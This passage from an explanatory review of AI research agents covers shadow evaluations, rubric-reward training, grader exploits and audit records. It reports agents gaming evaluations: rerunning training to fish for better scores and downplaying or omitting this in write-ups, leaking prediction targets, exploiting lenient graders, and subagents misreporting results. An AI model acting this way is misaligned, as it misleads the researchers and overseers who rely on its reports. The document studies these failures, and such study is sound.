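The same agent did run one very good control. After a harsh first review, it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. It should have planned this comparison before making that claim.

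### Negative reviews and unspent budgets

Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the graders' main objections, such as the hand-picked traits and the sweeping conclusion from a few failed signals. But it listed these alongside many minor complaints, and the agents gave major and minor points similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

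Narrowing a claim is reasonable when an agent can't afford the experiment that would defend it, but these agents could afford theirs. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its credit for model calls, and the TabPFN agent about 40 percent. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and cited its favourable verdict on early drafts in their final reports.

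Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents misjudged time because they learned from text about people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Agents also left part of their budget unused in a very different task. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), agents had to learn a model judge's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. More scores led to better results, but by default the agents did not use all the scores available to them.

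The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so they would have been rejected without review. Each agent had one $60 credit for the best outside reviewing tool, but only one used it.

The team read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, meaning hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper more convincing. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Some members of the team thought settling early for a negative result came close to reward hacking. Settling early was probably more honest than reward hacking, but a reader who trusted the TabPFN paper would still have accepted an unsupported conclusion.

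### The rerun and its limits

To test whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same budgets. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, and only a few hundred dollars remained when it began to write. Its experiments were again underpowered, and it made no new contribution. But it did find a dataset with real changes on which to test its alarm, and it preregistered its hypotheses and reported a negative result.

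Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team published the reviews and most of the underlying material, so others can check the judgments.

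Without a human control, nobody knows what score a good researcher new to the question would have earned in a week. The original work isn't a fair comparison, because it took much longer than six days and used far more computing time. The agents also had no option to say that they had failed to find an answer, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative-results paper. These limits make the exact scores hard to interpret, but a circular metric and a general claim based on a few failed attempts are still flaws.

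### The ideation–execution gap

The graders' praise for the agents' first hypotheses may also mean less than it seems, since an idea can look good until somebody tests it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured this effect in language processing in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Expert reviewers had already scored these ideas. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

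Because people did all the programming, the results reflect the ideas and not an agent's ability to carry them out. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI ideas before execution | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas after execution | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas before execution | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
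| Human ideas after execution | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Their scores then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but it doesn't establish whether they ended up worse.

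Si and colleagues also report an analysis that counts all 181 reviews separately, in which the human ideas do significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score. But the four or five reviews of each project are not independent, so the analysis by idea is more reliable.

The researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, which may explain part of the drop. But reviewers rated both groups' code the same for quality and found both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas. The researchers could change experimental details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. Since models are poor at choosing datasets and baselines, some of these changes probably improved the AI plans, and the drop might have been larger without them.

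In most cases, scores before execution correlated only weakly with scores afterwards. The model dates from 2024, so the size of the gap may well have changed. The study is still a good reason not to accept an agent's hypothesis just because experts find it plausible.

### What a fixed score changes

Agents do much better when somebody supplies a reliable score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Researchers measure progress by how much a method closes the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model could reach 80, a method that reaches 70 recovers half of the gap.

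According to *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary of the work, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the gap in five days, at a cost of $18,000. Two human experts had recovered 23 percent in seven days. With the invented numbers above, the agents would have reached 79.4 and the people 64.6. The agents had a shared forum for exchanging ideas and a server that scored their results. Nine agents in parallel can try far more methods than two people, so the result doesn't show that each agent had better ideas. But the extra attempts are an advantage if the goal is a better method.

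A fixed score narrows the gap between working code and an answered research question mainly because people have already done much of the validation. In the running example, "Raise accuracy on these 1,000 questions with at most four model calls each" is a task with a fixed score. Whoever set it has already chosen the benchmark and the metric and limited the compute. The agent can try fifty changes and keep the one that works best, and a bad idea shows up as a low score. "Does better search make language models more reliable?" is an open question. The agent would have to make those choices itself, and it would have no score to check whether it had chosen an easy benchmark or given up on a good idea too soon.

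The newsletter Import AI (2026) similarly said of the study by Wen and colleagues that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role left to the humans. That leaves out the choice of score, which determines whether success on the task carries over to other settings. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of models. The agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did well in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. The larger model and the audit provide the more valuable evidence, because they test the method beyond the score the agents were trying to raise.

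Inventing a method can be too hard for agents even when they have a score to measure it by. ResearchGym, a 2026 benchmark by Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, gives agents the data, baselines and test code from five recent papers but withholds the papers' methods. Agents have to devise their own and have succeeded only occasionally.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a harder test of the same kind that used newer models. Agents had to find a training technique as good as SDPO, which comes from a recent paper and has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong baseline to beat.

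On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that broke the rules, the figure was 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

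The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score to inflate in this way, which may be why they were more honest. A fixed score helps an agent find a better method, but the agent can also inflate it.

### Epoch AI's own work

Most paid research lies between a scored task and an open question. Epoch AI, which also built InnovationEval, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In the October edition, the best models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which each met 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

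One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. The code worked, but the agent reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own set-up had caused them. Hong and colleagues also found that models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run, the same weakness that SCOPE found in older models.

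A second edition followed on 17 November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Astra again averaged 65 percent. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is worrying for any agent that reviews itself.

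The employee standard is strict, and a report that meets 82 percent of the criteria may still save a person a lot of time. But the criteria it fails to meet can be the ones that determine whether a result is right, as in the pilot experiment.

### What causes the gap

Kirgis and colleagues think the main cause is poor judgment, together with a lack of creativity when a first approach fails. Some members of their team instead blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. Reasoning traces show that agents often ignored results that contradicted their conclusions, but this fits either explanation.

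A study of agents that choose their own questions also points to judgment. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers each assessed five papers twice. They gave the papers 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Such an experiment can be carried out without a mistake and still teach very little. However, AI reviewers are unreliable, and these two assessed only five papers.

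InnovationEval suggests that agents can also struggle when they already know what to try. Some newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they already knew a method that worked. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments, much as the Personas agent abandoned two of its three methods. Part of carrying out an experiment is working out whether a negative result comes from a wrong idea or wrong settings, and agents seem to find this as hard as having the idea.

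Others suspect the scaffold is at fault. When Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators beforehand whether a better scaffold could prevent a failure, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. The rerun in Codex failed in similar ways, so OpenClaw alone can't explain the failures. But in both scaffolds, the model made the important decisions. A stricter scaffold could stop the agent from dropping a hypothesis until a test had enough power, or require an experiment in reply to each serious criticism. ScientistTwo has something like the second requirement and gets better results, although it starts from a published method and a benchmark that measures success.

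More compute alone is unlikely to help. Two of the three shadow runs left most of their credit unspent, and Zhang and colleagues found that extra processors did not raise Codex's scores. More reasoning helped somewhat. Pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced much worse papers, so the team did not send them to the graders.

Newer models may have overtaken these results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems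 in theoretical physics and has done interesting and useful original academic research.

These are real advances, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent can design its own test of an empirical claim. METR's task was to make a training script run faster, and success could be measured by timing the script. TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 did so well, also supplied a scoring script with each problem. In Epoch's November study, the most recent evidence on less well-defined work, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 had a month earlier but still fell short.

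Fable 5's results may also understate what such a model can do. Kirgis and colleagues could not include it in their main experiments because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same restrictions applied in InnovationEval, they may have contributed to its failure there.

The team plans further shadow evaluations with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which already have successors. A factorial design would best separate the explanations, with old and new models working on the same questions in both loose and strict scaffolds. But the questions are hard to reuse. The Personas paper is now public, so its findings may be in a future model's training data, as SDPO apparently was for the newer models in InnovationEval. Testing each new generation of models therefore requires new unpublished papers and authors willing to spend days grading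 the answers.

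## Training agents in scientific method

A better scaffold can improve an agent's plans, as OptED did, while training changes the model itself. Training has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer within seconds, but nobody can check an experimental plan that way.

A research question has no single right plan. Two researchers could test the same component well using different datasets and baselines. Running a plan to see the results can take days. Published papers, the obvious source of examples, mostly leave out failed pilots and abandoned ideas, so a model can't learn from them when to drop an idea and when to persist.

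The simplest way to use such examples is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce them word by word. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on plans that another model had summarised from papers. The share of grading criteria that its plans met fell from 12.0 percent to 3.4 percent. The model copied the style of the examples, down to the opening word, but missed requirements that the task explicitly stated. The examples may be part of the cause, because they were vague and met only 24.1 percent of the criteria themselves.

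### Turning a rubric into a reward

Reinforcement learning worked better. A model makes several attempts at a task, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. People have to supply the grader but don't have to write perfect answers.

For plans, the grader can be a language model with a rubric. The reward R is the weighted share of the criteria that a plan meets:

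R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader considers it met and 0 if not. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares plans for the same task with one another. The advantage of plan i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four plans for testing the question-answering system in the running example (the rubric and scores are invented):

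| Criterion | Weight | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline gets equal compute and tuning | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Measures whether the search finds the right document | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tests A and B separately and together | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses questions worded differently from the passages | 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeats runs with several seeds | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
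| **Reward** | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22. Training makes plans 1 and 2 more likely and plans 3 and 4 less likely. Every word in a plan gets the same advantage, so training on this group also makes the repeated seeds in plans 3 and 4 less likely. Over many groups such accidental effects tend to cancel out, which is one reason this kind of training needs so many attempts.

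Only differences within a group count. If all four plans neglected the baseline, that flaw wouldn't lower any plan's advantage. Including a motivation study wouldn't raise a plan's score either, because this rubric doesn't include one. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If three plans score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, more than plan 1 gets in the table, even if the difference is only grading noise.

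### Extracting goals and rubrics from papers

Writing thousands of rubrics by hand would be expensive, so Goel and colleagues automated the work:

1. Llama 4 Maverick reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each one it writes a research goal describing the problem the researchers faced, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference solution.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 cuts each list to 10 criteria and keeps the best of the three sets.
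3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans.
4. A frozen copy of that model, as it was before training, grades the plans with the rubric and the reference solution in front of it.
5. GRPO updates the model in training, and the cycle repeats with other goals.

The grader is no more capable than the model it started from, but checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one. All the criteria count equally. A plan meets a criterion only if the relevant part also satisfies seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the trained model's plans met 29.7 percent of the criteria. The figure was 20.9 percent without the paper's own criteria and 19.8 percent without the general guidelines.

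The machine-learning dataset contains 6,872 training goals, each from a different conference paper. In one published example from the test set, the goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read before they use software tools. Some of the ten grading criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others add requirements that the goal doesn't state, such as a rule for when to stop revising. None requires a baseline or an ablation, so a plan could meet all ten without a fair comparison, unless the grader counted the omission as an overlooked flaw.

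### Safeguards against gaming

Longer plans touch on more criteria, and in early experiments the plans grew much longer during training. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted one point from the reward of any plan over 750 words, though the model could reason at any length beforehand. The grader was also too lenient, so they instructed it to list a plan's weaknesses before it considered the criteria.

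The researchers also monitored the training with a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores did not affect the reward. After about 120 steps, the scores from the model's own grader kept rising, but Claude's no longer kept pace. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The researchers chose the version from step 100.

### What experts thought of the plans

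For the final test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes per assessment, for a total of 225 hours. The table gives the share of assessments that favoured the trained model:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
| --- | --- |
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements better | 77.1% |
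| Sounder, including its treatment of confounds and rival hypotheses | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

The soundness result is encouraging because soundness is the quality agents most often lack. But the average overall score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the plans became more complicated. Claude detected this loss of efficiency during training, while the model's own grader recorded an improvement.

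When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice. Three experts who each independently chose the trained plan 70 percent of the time would produce a similar split, about 34 to 3. The unanimous verdicts therefore add little evidence beyond the 70 percent figure, and they suggest that the experts seldom agreed on which goals had shown the clearest improvement.

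The experts considered 84 percent of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. This supports including most of the items, but it doesn't show how many necessary items the rubrics left out.

Training also seemed to transfer between fields. Relative to its starting scores, a model trained on medical goals improved by 15 percent on machine-learning goals and by 17.5 percent on goals from recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects. It may have learned general habits such as thoroughness. However, three language models graded the plans using the same general guidelines as the training reward, so the trained model may also have learned to write plans that such graders score highly. On the machine-learning plans, the three graders' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

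### PaperGym

A plan can sometimes earn credit just by repeating its task. If the goal says that a system must work with any language model, and a grading criterion checks for the same thing, copying that sentence into the plan may satisfy the criterion. In *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a model that saw only the goal could infer 31.3 percent of the criteria in Goel's machine-learning dataset. Across the earlier datasets the team examined, this leakage ranged from 11.9 to 34.1 percent.

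PaperGym reduces the overlap to 3.7 percent by having a model write each question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. Each question has ten criteria. Most criteria are about the method, but 36 percent concern experiments. Some of the overlap in Goel's data was deliberate, because a plan should respect the constraints in its goal. Even so, a grader has to distinguish a plan that satisfies a constraint from one that only repeats it.

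Training uses each rubric twice. In the first stage, a copy of the model that can see the rubric acts as a teacher for a student that cannot. As the student writes a plan, the teacher calculates the probability of each possible next word, and the student learns to match those probabilities. The student therefore gets feedback on every word, rather than the single number a reward gives for the whole plan. In the second stage, the rubric is used to calculate a GRPO reward, with 70 percent of the weight on the paper's own criteria and 30 percent on general ones.

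The most relevant test, PaperGym-Design, includes the method in the question, so the model has only to design the experiments. These are the scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | PaperGym-Design score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7 |
| Teacher stage only | 18.0 |
| Reward stage only | 19.2 |
| Both stages | 21.9 |

Both stages helped, but much larger general-purpose models scored between 27.1 and 39.6 without this training, the highest score coming from Claude Sonnet 5. The criteria on experiments may also have contributed little. Training raised the design score of Wang and colleagues' smallest model from 8.6 to 10.5. When they dropped these criteria from the teacher stage, the score still rose to 9.9, about 70 percent of the full gain.

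DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the criteria, measured the leakage and scored the plans, so a flaw in its judgment could affect all three. No human experts judged the results. Model judges were unreliable at scoring ablation designs in AbGen, so a five-point gain on experimental design is hard to interpret.

### Where graders fail

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) measured how often models learn to exploit a grader. The researchers trained models with the same kind of reward, but on medical and scientific questions rather than research plans. Three stronger models then checked the criteria for which an answer had newly earned credit.

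With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three rejected 39 percent of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65 percent later. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, and all of them could occur with plans:

- The grader accepts part of a compound criterion. A plan gives the baseline equal compute but not equal tuning, and gets full credit.
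- It treats something implied as if the plan had stated it. A plan promises "robust results", and the grader credits it with several seeds.
- It accepts the right topic in place of the specific requirement. A plan mentions search quality but doesn't measure whether the search finds the right document.

A grading mistake on one plan affects the whole group. If plan 4 in the example includes a promise of a "fair comparison" and the grader wrongly credits it with equal compute and tuning, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Plan 3's advantage then falls from −0.45 to −1.18, the lowest in the group, even though plan 3 has not changed.

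Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a grader from the model family that Goel and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It wrongly credited 31 percent of all criteria in science and 37 percent in medicine. Goel's instruction to list weaknesses first probably reduces these errors, but the high error rate helps explain why Goel and colleagues had to stop training early.

A better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. After medical training with the stronger grader, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. Rubrics for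 plans have the same problem, since it is easier to list the experiments a plan should include than every unnecessary one it should leave out. This may partly explain why Goel's trained plans were less feasible.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each group of answers on a random part of the rubric, so that a fixed template scores well less reliably. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that deliberately biases graders so that researchers can study exploits such as flattery, self-praise and padding. Both papers address the grader or how it applies the rubric, without adding criteria that the rubric lacks.

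### Rewarding the right statistical answer

Some parts of scientific method have answers that a program can check. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to test hypotheses on existing data. Their benchmark, P-Bench, contains 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. The agent gets a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, runs it, and reports a verdict and a p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The correct answers come from reference analyses that the team reran and experts audited.

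In one task, the agent has to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the purity of the sample. A few extreme points create an apparent relationship. GPT-5.4 identified these points but ran an ordinary linear regression anyway and reported a discovery. A rank-based test, which is much less sensitive to extreme values, finds no significant relationship.

For training, a language model wrote 8,642 tasks with simulated data, and the correct analysis of each dataset supplied the answer. The model first imitated successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then learned by reinforcement. The reward gives 90 percent of its weight to the p-value and 10 percent to the verdict. It compares p-values by first converting them to z-scores, which measure how many standard errors a result lies from zero:

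reward = 0.9 × exp(−|z − z*|) + 0.1 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Here z comes from the agent's p-value and z* from the reference, and the formula treats any z-score above 5 as 5. Suppose the reference p-value is 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. An agent that reports 0.06 reaches the wrong verdict but earns a reward of 0.76, while one that reports 0.01 reaches the right verdict and earns only 0.63. The reward favours an accurate analysis over a correct verdict, because an agent could guess the verdict.

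These are the average success rates for a single attempt:

| Model | Easy: verdict right | Easy: verdict and p-value right | Hard: verdict right | Hard: verdict and p-value right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B, after training | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

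The training clearly helped. The lead over GPT-5.4 in the last column is much less certain, because a difference of 2.5 points on 222 tasks could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 already has successors. The hard tasks remain hard for all of these models. An agent that always gave the more common verdict would be right at least half the time.

Much of the improvement came from finishing the task. Miao and colleagues ran the 7B version of Fisher-R1 and its untrained counterpart once each on every task. Operational failures fell from 185 to 36 with training, while wrong choices of test fell only from 50 to 29. The training also did not cover searching through many analyses, since every task involves a single test at a fixed threshold.

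### Simulated experiments and rewarded steps

In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) trained a model to plan data collection as well as test hypotheses. In each simulated laboratory, the agent gets a claimed treatment effect, the laboratory's data, a budget, and a rule for judging the claim. It analyses the data, decides how large a replication to run, runs it in the simulation, and gives a final verdict. A program checks the analyses and the decisions. If the laboratory assigned treatments to whole cages, for example, an agent that counts each animal as independent fails.

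After reinforcement learning on 384 such worlds, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 72.1 percent of attempts on new ones, up from 22.1 percent. But on a related task, comparing two measuring methods, its success rate went from 14.1 to 12.5 percent. In a second run, a third of the training worlds involved such comparisons, and the model succeeded on 32.8 percent of comparisons but only 58.3 percent of replications. Each run used a single training seed. The skill transferred much less than Goel's results suggest, although the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison. Rubric scores may transfer more easily than the ability to reach a correct verdict.

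An agent can also reach a correct answer with a poor method. In another experiment, Lorup trained the model on its own successful attempts at a range of puzzles. One puzzle required it to measure the joint effect of two causes by intervening. After training, the model answered 19 of 24 such questions without intervening, up from 5 of 23, while its success on that family of puzzles hardly changed. Estimates from observation alone were sometimes close enough to count as correct, so the training examples could include such guesses. Lorup recommends training only on successes in which the agent ran the necessary experiment.

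*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents directly for the steps they take in an analysis. For each dataset, a hidden graph lists the steps of a reference analysis, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking its assumptions, and shows which steps must come before others. If there are four steps and a final submission, each earns 0.2 when a program verifies it. Repeated steps earn nothing, and an agent can't submit its findings until it has completed the other steps. This makes shortcuts much harder. However, an agent that does several valid steps at once also earns nothing for them, and a sound analysis that departs from the graph may fail.

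### Running experiments for a reward

The most direct reward is the result of the experiment itself. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs the code on two problems. The first is training a small language model to do mathematics more accurately, and the second is reducing a small language model's loss, or prediction error, after a fixed training time.

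The researchers trained Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, rewarding each idea with its measured result, or zero if it failed to run. Each round of the mathematics problem tested 256 ideas on 256 GPUs. Each round of the other problem tested 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs for 25 minutes, or about 430 GPU-hours. The 68 rounds they report would take up to 29,000 GPU-hours.

The average reward on the mathematics problem rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round did not improve. The final average, which includes failed ideas, was still below the unmodified baseline's accuracy of 0.480. On the other problem, the model settled on two simple changes that nearly always ran. They accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 at the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so training also shortened the reasoning. This is a poor outcome for research, where one very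 good idea is worth more than many safe ones.

Evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and shows the model its earlier results, did better. The best mathematics recipe scored 69.4 percent, a 21-point gain, but much of that gain came from careful tuning, and the search did not require equal tuning for the baseline. The team also chose the recipe using the same validation score it reports, so some of the gain may be luck, though surely not most of it.

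Running the code doesn't stop models from gaming the evaluation either. During development, models repeatedly changed the network in ways that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to lock the evaluation settings and have the network predict one word at a time. They did not test whether the winning ideas worked on larger models or other datasets.

The three kinds of reward compare as follows:

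| Reward | Cost of scoring one attempt | Coverage | What a model can exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric | One or more model calls | Any field with papers to draw on, including medicine | Lenient grading and faults the rubric leaves out |
| Reference answer | Usually a short analysis or simulation | Questions with a known answer | Guesses and shortcuts that reach the right answer |
| Execution | Up to 3.3 processor-hours for one pre-training idea | Computational problems with a fixed score | Test leaks, unequal tuning and lucky runs |

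Predicting the results of experiments could reduce the computing time spent running them. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on more than 2,600 records of past experiments. Those experiments had taken over 171,000 processor-hours, or about 66 each. Giving a model relevant research knowledge could improve its ranking of proposed changes more than switching models or adding reasoning alone. But an agent trained on predicted results could learn to exploit the predictor's errors, much as it can exploit a lenient grader.

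### Whether better plans lead to better findings

None of these studies shows that training on rubrics leads to better-validated findings. Goel and colleagues never ran the plans, and their experts only predicted that the trained plans would lead to better results. PaperGym's evidence comes entirely from a model judge. Lorup's agent did reach more correct conclusions, but in simulated laboratories that supplied the decision rule.

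The ideation–execution study gives some reason to doubt the forecast. Si and colleagues found a moderately negative correlation between how exciting reviewers thought an AI idea was beforehand and how exciting they found the finished project. Rubric training, like a simulated reviewer's score, selects for plans that look good before anyone runs them. Those plans can still be good, because giving the baseline equal compute improves a plan whatever the result.

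A direct test would have the same agent carry out plans from the trained and untrained models, with the same goals and budget, and have somebody else check the resulting claims on new data. Suppose 50 percent of the claims from the untrained model's plans held up, and 60 percent of those from the trained model's plans. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power would take about 385 projects per model, or somewhat fewer if the projects were paired by goal. At ScientistTwo's price of $3,765 per paper, the projects would cost $2.9 million, not including the cost of checking the claims. At ResearchArena's $9 per paper they would cost about $7,000, but half of ResearchArena's papers were underpowered, so many of the claims would be too uncertain to compare.

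## Checking experiments that agents have designed

Anyone checking an agent's claims needs the finished paper and a record of how the agent got from its first plan to its reported results. In the running example, the paper reports 76 percent for the new system and 70 for the original. The programs may have produced exactly those numbers even if the new system is no better. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did no better than chance when it was given only the papers.

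### The audit record

Each item in the record helps with particular rival explanations:

| Item | What to look for in the example | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan as first written | Whether the agent chose the benchmark before it saw any scores, and planned to test keyword search | Easy benchmark |
| Every run attempted, including failures | Forty settings tried for the new system and one for the original | Unequal tuning |
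| The seed and score of each run | Whether the original sometimes reaches 75 | Lucky seed |
| Logs of model calls and retrieved documents | Calls per question for each system, and any retrieved page that lists the answers | More compute, data leakage |
| The rule for selecting results | Whether the agent picked its final version by development scores or test scores | Data leakage, lucky seed |
| A link from each reported number to its file | Whether the 72 for component A alone comes from a run in which B was really off | Only one component matters |

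The record alone rarely rules out an explanation. If the logs show that the new system makes 3.3 model calls per question and the original makes one, the extra compute may explain the gain, and someone still has to compare the two systems at equal compute to find out. But the checker has learned within minutes which run is missing.

The agent shouldn't keep this record itself, because it could leave out abandoned runs, which reveal unequal tuning and lucky seeds. The program that launches each run should record it where the agent can't edit the entry. A complete record also shows any trials the agent ran before preregistering the experiment, because their entries have earlier dates.

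### Tracing a number to its run

The last item in the table matters because a number can be genuine and still belong to another experiment. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. They traced results from 18 of the agents' papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different run, model or metric. One paper reported a standard deviation from another ablation as its method's error. Another gave a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

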